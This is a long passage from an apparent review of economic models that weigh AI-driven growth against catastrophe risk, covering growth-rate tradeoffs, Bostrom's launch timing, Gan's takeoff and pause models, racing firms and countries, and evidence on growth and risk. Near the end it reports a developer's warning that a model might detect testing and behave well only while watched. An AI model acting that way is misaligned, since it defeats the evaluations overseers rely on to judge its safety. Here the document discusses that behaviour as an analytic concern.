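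### The risk-minimizing growth rate

The December 2025 revision combines the two kinds of danger in one quantity, the growth rate of technology that minimizes cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the abstract that this rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that rate, faster development raises consumption and lowers total risk, so there is no trade-off. Beyond it, faster development increases total risk, and society has to weigh growth against safety, as Jones does.

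This example, which is not theirs, shows how such a rate arises. Suppose humanity must cross a dangerous range of technology, and at today's speed the yearly hazards add up to 0.5. Part of this is state risk, and the rest is transition risk with zeta at 2. Doubling the speed halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk.

| Speed | Survival if 0.4 is state risk and 0.1 transition risk | Survival if 0.1 is state risk and 0.4 transition risk |
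|---|---|---|
| A quarter of today's | 20% | 61% |
| Half | 43% | 67% |
| Today's | 61% | 61% |
| Double | 67% | 43% |
| Four times | 61% | 20% |

The risk-minimizing speed is double today's in the middle column and half today's in the last. Someone who knew only that the total was 0.5 could not tell whether to speed up or slow down.

If there is any state risk at all, the risk-minimizing rate "remains positive", according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. At a speed of zero, people stay at a dangerous level forever. But that rate can be very low. If state risk in the example were a ten-thousandth of transition risk, the safest speed would be a hundredth of today's.

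2PM goes further, concluding that if danger already exists, slowing technological progress usually makes civilization more likely to fail. This follows only if technology is now advancing more slowly than the rate that minimizes risk. If it is advancing faster, slowing down lowers total risk. The paper's result rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy whenever there is state risk, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be more dangerous.

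A participant in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum discussion, raises a different objection. If the present hazard is low and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than growing through the peak. For example, the present hazard might be 0.01 percent a year and the cumulative hazard of growing through the peak might be 2, which 14 percent of civilizations would survive. A stagnant society would then have better odds of survival for the next 20,000 years. On Cowen's horizon, society should clearly stagnate, and only someone who gives great weight to the very distant future should choose growth. The objection fails if nobody can stop growth. The participant also suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety while growth continues.

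The claim has become more careful over time. According to one 2024 abstract of the working paper, acceleration typically lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs. Another abstract limits this to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together. The December 2024 full text describes the supposed trade-off between growth and survival as "typically illusory", but in the 2025 abstract the trade-off exists above a certain growth rate. Cowen, whom the authors thank for comments in 2024, posted the 2025 abstract on Marginal Revolution and added only "Self-recommending…".

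### Which exceptions apply to AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner name three things that could make acceleration dangerous: extreme policy failures, hazard that comes from acceleration itself, and acceleration that favors some sectors over others. They also warn that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth is that it brings strict regulation sooner. They say nothing in the paper supports the view, possibly expressed in the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, that society should never give up much consumption for safety.

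An AI boom is by definition not sector-neutral, though AI could speed up many other fields. Its effect on total risk depends on whether protection speeds up too. In one example from the paper, the hazard equals technology multiplied by a protective factor that falls in inverse proportion to the square of time, however fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If technology grows with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard adds up without limit, and catastrophe is certain.

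Laws, treaties and inspection systems for AI may well behave like that protective factor. If government takes about 30 years to adapt to AI, as Cowen expects, protection that depends on it will lag behind the technology, and the model's exception applies. But AI might speed up vaccines and the detection of new diseases as much as it speeds up the threats. The authors note that in practice society can often hasten protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, which may reduce risk more than changing the overall speed of technology.

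AI also seems to carry a great deal of transition risk. Training a system more capable than any before it and giving it access to the world is not obviously less dangerous if people do it sooner. If each new system has its own independent chance of causing a disaster, zeta is 1 and speed does not change the total risk. If developers need time to study one system before they can safely build the next, zeta is above 1. The second case seems more realistic, since almost all safety research on an AI system requires that system, or one like it, to exist first. But AI could carry state risk too, for example if it made weapons permanently easier to build.

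The value of a pause depends on how much of the risk comes from existing technology and how much from the transition to new technology. If existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, halting all progress for five years adds about half a percentage point of risk. The halt improves the odds of survival if the extra time lowers the transition risk by more than that. For anyone who thinks AI has a 5 or 10 percent chance of causing extinction, this condition is easy to meet, provided the time is used well and rivals also stop.

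Policy failure is the most serious exception, because the second way growth lowers risk depends on society buying the safety it wants. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefit of growth. They also cite Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who argue that the response to existential risk is far from optimal even for people who discount the future at conventional rates. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is probably far too low, because it omits the cost of regulation and of work that also guards against smaller disasters.

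The new model still has a single planner, so it does not address Shulman's earlier objection that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear each other. It also does not resolve the worry that AI may decide humanity's fate before growth makes anyone safer, because the planner waits about 25 years before spending anything on safety and the ten-year leap takes a century to lower total risk.

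People might also lose control of the choice. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner consider an economy run by a transformative AI. They expect the AI to take extinction risk into account, unless its values were fixed before anyone realized that consumption raises the risk. In that case, it might underestimate the danger and never spend anything to reduce it, however rich the economy became.

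### Aschenbrenner's advice on AI

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on AI, in mid-2024, a few months before the new version of the paper. He had worked at OpenAI, and the December paper lists his affiliation as Situational Awareness LP, his investment firm. According to *AI acceleration*, James Pethokoukis's article in the newsletter *Faster, please!*, Aschenbrenner predicts human-level AI by the late 2020s, after which automated AI researchers could speed up progress so much that superintelligence soon follows. He expects the US government to take over the effort by 2027 or 2028, because he thinks it's insane to suppose the government would leave superintelligence to a startup.

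Aschenbrenner proposes tighter security at AI companies so that China cannot steal their work, computing infrastructure built in the United States, a joint project between government and industry, and a coalition of democracies that would also limit the spread of the technology. He considers the alignment problem solvable. In Pethokoukis's summary, the greatest danger is that superintelligence would give many people cheap access to new means of mass destruction. Aschenbrenner also fears a permanent dictatorship, particularly if China gets there first, and warns that racing through an intelligence explosion to beat other countries would create extreme risks.

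These proposals don't follow from the model. The cheap weapons are a state risk, which would favour moving quickly to a world with good defences. The race is a transition risk that grows with speed, and if zeta is well above 1, the model favours slowing down. In the essay, Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead because of what its rivals would do, but the model doesn't include rivals. Better security and limits on the spread of AI do fit the paper's preference for targeted measures over a general slowdown, though they would make just as much sense to someone who rejected the model.

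Pethokoukis reads the two works together and concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. In his example, making AI safe takes ten steps, and completing them in five years instead of 20 reduces total exposure to danger. This is true if the danger comes from the years between the steps. If it comes from the steps themselves, hurrying doesn't reduce it, and increases it if each step depends on lessons from the one before.

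## 2023 to 2026: models of learning, pausing and racing

In most of the models so far, the planner knows how dangerous the technology is. Jones's planner compares a known hazard with a known growth rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's knows the hazard at every level of technology. In reality nobody knows how dangerous AI will be, but people can learn more, and how much they learn depends partly on how fast they develop it. In 2023 economists began to model the pace of a dangerous technology as something society chooses while it is still learning about the danger, and by 2026 they had added safety research and rivals to these models.

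### Waiting to learn and using to learn

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024, first circulated in 2023) models a technology that could speed up growth in many sectors but might also cause serious harm. Society learns more about the risk over time. The planner adopts the technology gradually, letting it into more of the economy as each year without bad news makes serious harm look less likely. Contrary to the usual argument for growth, if the harm would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, because a mistake would do more damage.

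Joshua Gans (2025) generally favours faster adoption. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) attribute the difference between his results and Acemoglu and Lensman's to how people learn about a technology. People learn by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model but by doing in Gans's, where delaying adoption therefore also delays learning.

An invented example shows how much the best plan depends on this assumption. Suppose full use of a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and causes a loss of 300 if it is harmful, the chance of harm is 20 percent, and nobody can withdraw the technology afterwards. Adopting it fully today is worth 20 on average. Each year of delay reduces the value of a safe technology by 5. If people will learn within a year whether it is safe, even without using it, the best plan is to wait and adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 76. If they can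 learn this only by using it, waiting a year reveals nothing. A one-year trial at a tenth of full scale is then much better, and is worth about 70 if it shows whether the technology is safe.

The trial does so well because it causes only a tenth of the harm when things go wrong. If even a small trial could cause the whole loss, the trial would be worth about 16, less than adopting the technology outright. Learning by doing therefore suits harms that appear on a small scale first, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs, but is poorly suited to the risk of extinction.

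In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, people learn in both ways at once. A company scales up a technology and can never scale it back. It gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from harm, so it wants to scale up too fast. The regulator does not know how much the company is learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator resets it as evidence comes in.

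The intuition behind the proof is that the regulator, given what it knows, could do no better by steering the technology itself. The speed limit allows exactly the path the regulator would choose. A company that goes slower than the limit has either learned something discouraging or wants to keep the option of stopping. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society, any caution it chooses is good for society too. Other policies can match the speed limit in the worst case, but it is the only one the regulator would still want to keep at every later stage.

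This determines the form of the rule but not the speed. The harm in the model also builds up while society survives and can react, unlike extinction. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that going slowly gives time to make a technology safer as well as to learn about it. How slowly to go depends on how quickly safety improves, and Bostrom has quantified this relationship.

### Bostrom's timing for people now alive

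Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed relied on counting everyone who might ever live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he works out when superintelligence should arrive if only people now alive count. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure disease and ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, rather than to someone playing Russian roulette.

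People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average. If superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. The 97 percent limit depends on valuing 1,400 more years of life 35 times as much as 40 more. Bostrom grants that most people don't value lifespan this way, since few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

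Delaying the launch is usually an option too, and safety work may lower the risk in the meantime. In the next version of Bostrom's model, the chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. Each year of waiting gives every living person about a 2.5 percent chance of dying before the launch, but makes the launch less likely to kill them. The best time to launch is when these two effects balance. The table shows some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last column, which follows from the same assumptions but is not Bostrom's, shows the risk at which further waiting is no longer worthwhile.

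| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait if risk starts at 5% | If it starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety both lead to short waits before deploying AI. When safety improves by 1 percent a year, waiting removes too little risk to make up for the deaths in the meantime, so people should accept even a 50 percent risk of catastrophe immediately. When it improves by 90 percent a year, the safety work is soon done.

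Bostrom then discounts future years at 3 percent, assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, and adds some aversion to gambling with one's lifespan. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait lengthens to 1.1 years, and the risk at launch is still about 18 percent.

Safety research may also speed up once researchers have the real system to study. In one of Bostrom's schedules, risk falls 5 percent a year for the five years before AGI is available. It then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, at 25 percent for another year, and slowly after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause between having AGI and deploying it is about nine months. A planner who could also choose how soon AGI arrived would skip the five slow years and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".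 It depends heavily on the burst of safety progress after AGI arrives, and the size of that burst is a guess.

The best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and can't wait as long, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier. Better medicine makes it later. If AGI were available today with a 50 percent risk, and ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to the level of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If medicine can deliver some of the cures Cowen expects without the help of superintelligence, there is less reason to hurry.

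### When future generations count

Bostrom leaves future generations to later work, but he notes that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view, which counts everyone who might ever live. His assumptions allow a rough estimate of the best delay. Suppose civilization faces an existential risk of 0.1 percent a year from other causes, a successful launch ends that risk, and only long-term survival matters. The annual loss from waiting is then 0.1 percent instead of 2.5 percent. If AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from 8 months to about 29 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 1 percent. With the burst of safety progress described above, and AGI available today, the best delay grows from 1.3 years to about 33.

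The answer barely changes on Cowen's 800-year horizon. A year of delay then gives up at most one eight-hundredth of the future, which justifies a wait of at least 27 years in the first case. Cowen counts future people in full, so he cannot rely on Bostrom's 97 percent figure. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's factual assumptions and Cowen's view of whose lives count should want to wait for decades, provided that safety keeps improving and everyone else waits too.

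People alive today may care about more than their own extra years of life. Bostrom considers their concern for relatives and friends, and concludes that the concern of the old for the young and of the young for the old might roughly cancel out. This reasoning leaves out the wish for humanity to outlive them, which is common enough to matter.

He also warns against treating his dates as policy recommendations. A pause that comes too early may discredit later ones. Work may move to less careful countries or to the military, and enforcing a pause may require the kind of control that led Cowen to reject the hobbit society. Hardware may accumulate during a pause, so that progress speeds up sharply when the pause ends.

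### Calls to pace AI in 2026

Slowing AI became a public proposal in 2026. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July. On 5 August the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published options for slowing the leading US companies, which the economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, summarizes:

- a temporary pause in which all computing power serves customers
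- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, for example 70 and 25 percent
- a rule that companies may use only older models, for example nine months old, to do AI research
- a cap on the existential risk each company may create, for example 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors

Dario Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan describes it, Amodei argues that slower gains in capability could allow an extra year or two for alignment, testing, and research into what happens inside AI models. The news agency ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman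 pledged that OpenAI would match it.

These proposals assume that extra time makes AI safer and that this time is limited. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading companies stopped.

### Gan's takeoff model

Li Gan of Texas A&M University (not the Joshua Gans of the learning model) modeled these proposals mathematically in a series of preprints dated November 2026. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and reports that he checked all of its output. All the figures below come from these preprints, and Gan presents them as a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not as estimates.

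The model follows one AI company whose computing power, or compute, doubles every six months. At full speed the company uses 50 percent of its compute for research that makes its models more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms the top human experts at virtually all mental work. It grows at the speed

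Ḟ = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the company's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and ε is one half, so quadrupling compute doubles the speed. The term φ(F) rises tenfold over the period because better models are better at AI research. At full speed the takeoff takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The hazard per month is

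λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state risk of using a model of capability F for a month. The term k(F) × Ḟ is the transition risk of moving to a stronger model, which Gan calls step hazard. Knowledge lowers both risks, for the current model and every later one. Going slower does not change the total step hazard, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when zeta is 1. It helps only by giving safety research more time, but it adds months of state risk.

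In the scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, split equally between the two sources. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The AI Futures Project also guessed that strict oversight would cut the risk to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a year's pause with ordinary safety work, and infers that a month of such work removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Because the model starts from this guess about how well a year's pause would work, it can't be used to test whether one would.

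### When a delay saves risk

A short pause lowers total risk when

knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead > hazard per month of standing still

At the start of the takeoff, the left side is 0.086 × 1.39, or about 0.12, and the right side is about 0.002, so pausing is well worthwhile. The advantage shrinks as the company advances, because the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge has less future danger to reduce. After month 15.9, a pause with ordinary safety work raises the risk.

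If the company also moves its capability researchers' compute into safety during a one-year pause at the start, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. This result supports an early pause, while Bostrom favours a late one. Gan tests Bostrom's reason for waiting by assuming that the productivity of safety research triples as models improve and that half of early knowledge goes out of date.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start the pause | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
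|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a real difference only when both changes occur, and then it gains about three percentage points. But a tripling is small compared with Bostrom's assumption, in the schedule above, that the first months with a working AGI reduce risk about 23 times as fast as the years before. The two disagree mainly about how much researchers can learn from today's systems, and AI companies could start to answer that question with their own records.

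### What growing compute does to a pause

In Gan's model, compute keeps doubling while the company waits, so after a year's pause it has four times as much. Before the pause, the company could have used half its compute for capability research. It can now follow that same path, a year late, with only one eighth. The rest can go to safety research or customers, so the company gives up less to make the later stages safe.

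The danger is that the company uses the extra compute to race ahead. Gan looks at a year's pause at the start of the takeoff in which nobody learns anything about safety, after which the company puts half its compute back into capability research. The risk still falls by 4.7 percentage points, because the company spends 12 more months with a fairly harmless model and then less time at each of the dangerous levels.

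That odd result holds only if step hazard is proportional to speed. If doubling the speed quadrupled the monthly step hazard, as when zeta is 2, the same pause would raise the risk from 75 to about 78 percent, though this calculation is not Gan's. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project worry about this kind of leap after a pause. A pause is safer if the rules also limit how fast companies may move once it ends.

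### Promising safety without knowing whether safety research works

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. If it has no effect, slowing down can increase the risk. Under that assumption, in Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and raising safety research to 25 percent adds 5.4 percentage points to the risk, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. Making companies do research with older models adds 16.8 percentage points, because that rule slows progress most near the end.

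A regulator might instead promise that the hazard will never exceed some monthly ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. If research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and all compute goes into it, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them together take 17.2. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the year's delay extends this to 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed.

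Gan also finds a plan that works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. The company spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then follows its original path a year late, with one eighth of its compute on capability and the rest on safety. At 69 percent productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but this reduces the value of five years of service by only 13 percent, because most of that value comes later, when the models are better. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety work reduces the value by 4.1 percent and also leaves a risk of 8 percent. If productivity might be only half that, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

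The hazard ceiling alone gives little protection. If all three companies stayed at it for 30 months, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be 77 percent. The plans do well because the hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

Gan reports that these productivity thresholds would be the same if full speed carried a risk of 25, 10 or 5 percent instead of 75 percent, and the regulator tightened the ceiling to match. But a stricter ceiling removes less risk when full speed is less dangerous, so the case for imposing it is weaker.

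A company can also make AI safer without delaying it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a company that moves compute from customers to safety research, most heavily at the beginning, and leaves capability research alone. Customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would have received during the takeoff. A starting risk of 75 percent falls to 51 percent, and one of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Rules that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss to customers. This result fits Trammell and Aschenbrenner's advice to speed up protective technology.

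### What rivals do to the planner's answer

Unlike Jones's planner, who can switch AI off for everyone, a company in a race can switch off only its own. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

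Once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part. Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a company, that a catastrophe costs every company 300, and that AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing one. Each company would prefer that nobody built it, since even the winner expects to lose 60. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 120, and one that joins with an even chance of winning expects to lose 90. Joining still pays if it raises the chance of catastrophe to 45 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

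Competition can therefore lead to a different outcome from the one a planner would choose. Evidence that AI is riskier than people thought would make Jones's planner stop sooner, but it might not slow a crowded race at all. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer if there are fewer companies than the critical number and more dangerous if there are more. A tax on AI chips, which Jones suggested as a way to fund safety research, would reduce those resources, so it could raise the risk if only a few companies were racing, unless the research offset the increase.

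UChicago Harris also reports that when a company can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too, and that a public AI project that prioritizes safety could have a similar effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support industry-wide rules because the rules relieve them of pressure to cut corners, as well as out of public spirit. Amodei's essay and Altman's quick agreement fit that account, but they also fit sincere alarm. Gan applies his takeoff model to racing companies in another of the preprints, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

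Rivalry between countries matters more to Cowen, whose main argument against slowing AI is that China would go ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to absorb as the gap closes, so it needs a year to catch up. The leader can therefore pause alone for a year before losing its lead, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader's companies lowers the leader's own risk but raises global risk, because the follower catches up when the leader's models are already very capable.

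Cowen is therefore right that a country can't pause alone for long. An agreement can last longer if each country can detect a secret project in time to respond. In Gan's model, two countries keep an agreement as long as each gains at least as much from cooperating as it spends on the monitoring needed to deter cheating. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could make the same progress in less and less time. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 after two years. In Gan's example, cooperation stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

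Verified safety research by both countries would extend the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months. Doubling that cost would rule out an agreement from the start. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. To last that long in Gan's model, an agreement would need much cheaper monitoring or much faster responses to cheating, or it would have to limit the growth of compute itself.

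## How the models' assumptions compare with the evidence

The models of growth and catastrophe depend on a few inputs that their builders mostly had to guess. By late 2026 there was some evidence on each input, though the evidence on growth is much better than the evidence on risk.

### How much AI raises growth

AI has changed what American companies invest in but has not yet clearly changed how fast the economy grows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) document a sharp rise in data centre spending and rapid adoption of AI, although most firms still use it lightly or not at all. They find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. Productivity growth has picked up recently, but they think the causes probably predate generative AI.

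Quarterly figures are too noisy to show whether AI is raising growth. Economists put the underlying trend of US growth at around 2 percent a year, according to *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* calculate that imports of AI equipment took 1.5 points off that rate. But statisticians subtract imports only because they have already counted the same equipment as investment, so an imported chip leaves GDP unchanged when a company installs it. Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* reports that economists at the Royal Bank of Canada find a neutral effect in Canada, which imports 75 percent of such equipment. Because quarterly growth can be this far from its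 trend, the half-point gain that Cowen forecasts would be hard to detect for years.

The clearest productivity gains are in the information sector, which includes software. Since generative AI arrived, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026). But the sector produces only about a twentieth of US output, so five extra percentage points of productivity growth there would add about a quarter of a point to national growth.

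GDP also misses some of the value AI provides, which matters to Cowen because he wants to maximize Wealth Plus. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that by early 2026 American consumers got $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, a little under 0.6 percent of GDP. The figure rose 54 percent in a year, an increase worth about 0.2 percent of GDP. In the Sana interview, Cowen says that workers who now finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes take the rest of the time as leisure, which nobody measures.

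Forecasts of future growth vary far more than these measurements. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) compares five studies. At the low end, AI raises GDP by a few percent over a decade, or roughly 0.3 percentage points of growth a year. At the high end, growth becomes explosive because AI speeds up the production of ideas and replaces human labour. One of the five scenarios is human extinction. The paper notes that the low forecasts assume models like GPT-4 and slow adoption, while the high ones assume AGI that improves itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI will be able to do, and economic data from 2026 can't resolve it.

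Jones uses a model of automation to explain why even a powerful technology might not raise growth. Production requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another. Each year machines take over a fraction θ of the tasks that people still do, and people concentrate on the rest. In the long run output per person grows at the rate θ/(1 − σ), where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. If σ is one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces 2 percent growth, and automating 2 percent produces 4 percent growth.

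Growth speeds up in this model only if automation speeds up. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all automated tasks, but US growth stayed at about 2 percent throughout. Jones says that AI may be the latest great idea that keeps growth from slowing, though he calls this the pessimistic view. The exception is full automation of research, where more machines produce more ideas without more researchers, and growth can explode.

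Some evidence on that exception comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, which studied the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The gain comes mainly from AI that helps researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. This is a large acceleration in one kind of research at one company, but falls well short of the condition for an explosion.

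### How large the risk is

Surveys of the risk are older than the growth data and harder to interpret. In a large 2023 survey of computer scientists that O'Neill and colleagues cite, about two thirds thought advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events, have been much less worried. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent. The median estimate among AI experts in the tournament was about 3 percent.

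The estimates differ partly because the questions differed. The tournament asked about extinction by a particular date, while "outcomes as catastrophic as human extinction" could include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The 75 percent figure in Gan's scenario is the chance of losing control of AI if companies develop it at full speed. Jones's models count only death, so they can't be used to value a future in which people survive without power.

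Respondents in 2023 also expected AI to take longer than many people now expect. They gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047. O'Neill and colleagues report that the median date for the first general AI system on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by April 2026. An earlier arrival concentrates the danger in fewer years and leaves less time for safety research, though it does not necessarily make catastrophe more likely.

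Developers cannot reliably measure the danger. In the draft prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that a model might detect that it was being tested, which the company called a "significant limitation" on its ability to judge the model's safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. This is a problem for the economic models in which society learns about a technology by waiting or by trying it on a small scale, because a year without bad news is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous system would behave well during tests.

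### What the estimates imply for Jones's rule

Jones's rule for when to stop using AI compares growth with a yearly hazard, but survey respondents usually give a single probability. If a probability p is spread evenly over N years, the yearly hazard is −ln(1 − p)/N. A 5 percent risk over 20 years is about 0.26 percent a year.

Under the rule, AI is worth using as long as the hazard is below the growth gain divided by the value of a year of life. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, half a percentage point of extra growth justifies a hazard of up to about 0.08 percent a year, and ten extra points justify about 1.7 percent. The table shows how much extra growth would justify various estimates of the risk. The calculations are illustrative and do not come from Jones.

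| Estimated risk | Yearly hazard | Extra growth needed, in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.005% | 0.03 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI experts, 2022) | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 5% over 100 years | 0.05% | 0.3 |
| 5% over 20 years | 0.26% | 1.5 |
| 10% over 20 years | 0.53% | 3.2 |
| 33% over 20 years | 2.0% | 12 |

Cowen's extra half point of growth is enough to justify the risk in the first three rows of the table but not in the others. With that gain, a 5 percent risk is acceptable if it is spread over a century but not if it falls within two decades, so the timing of the risk matters as well as its size. The 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider possible would be two or three points above the current rate, which would justify a 5 percent risk over 20 years but not a 10 percent one.

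These thresholds are rough. If a year of life is worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, the growth needed falls by a quarter. The rule also leaves out longer lives, the option of waiting for safer AI, and growth that would happen anyway.

The conversion also assumes that the danger and the growth arrive together. If the danger comes in a short transition and the faster growth continues afterwards, the total risk should be compared with the total gain in income. With logarithmic utility and no other growth, a one-off 5 percent risk of extinction is worth accepting if it eventually makes everyone at least 37 percent richer. That would take about 63 years with an extra half a percentage point of annual growth, or about three years with an extra ten points.

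### Whether wealth buys safety

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's case for growth depends on richer societies spending more on safety. Richer societies do spend more on health, but people buy health care mostly for themselves. AI companies are a closer test, because they have become rich very quickly and they create the danger themselves.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. In a sample week in July, the company devoted 6 percent of its AI research computing power to safety, according to The Indian Express. Safety's share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Gan notes that the 6 percent estimate relies on best-effort labels. The company has not disclosed how much it spends on safety and says the returns on that spending are unclear.

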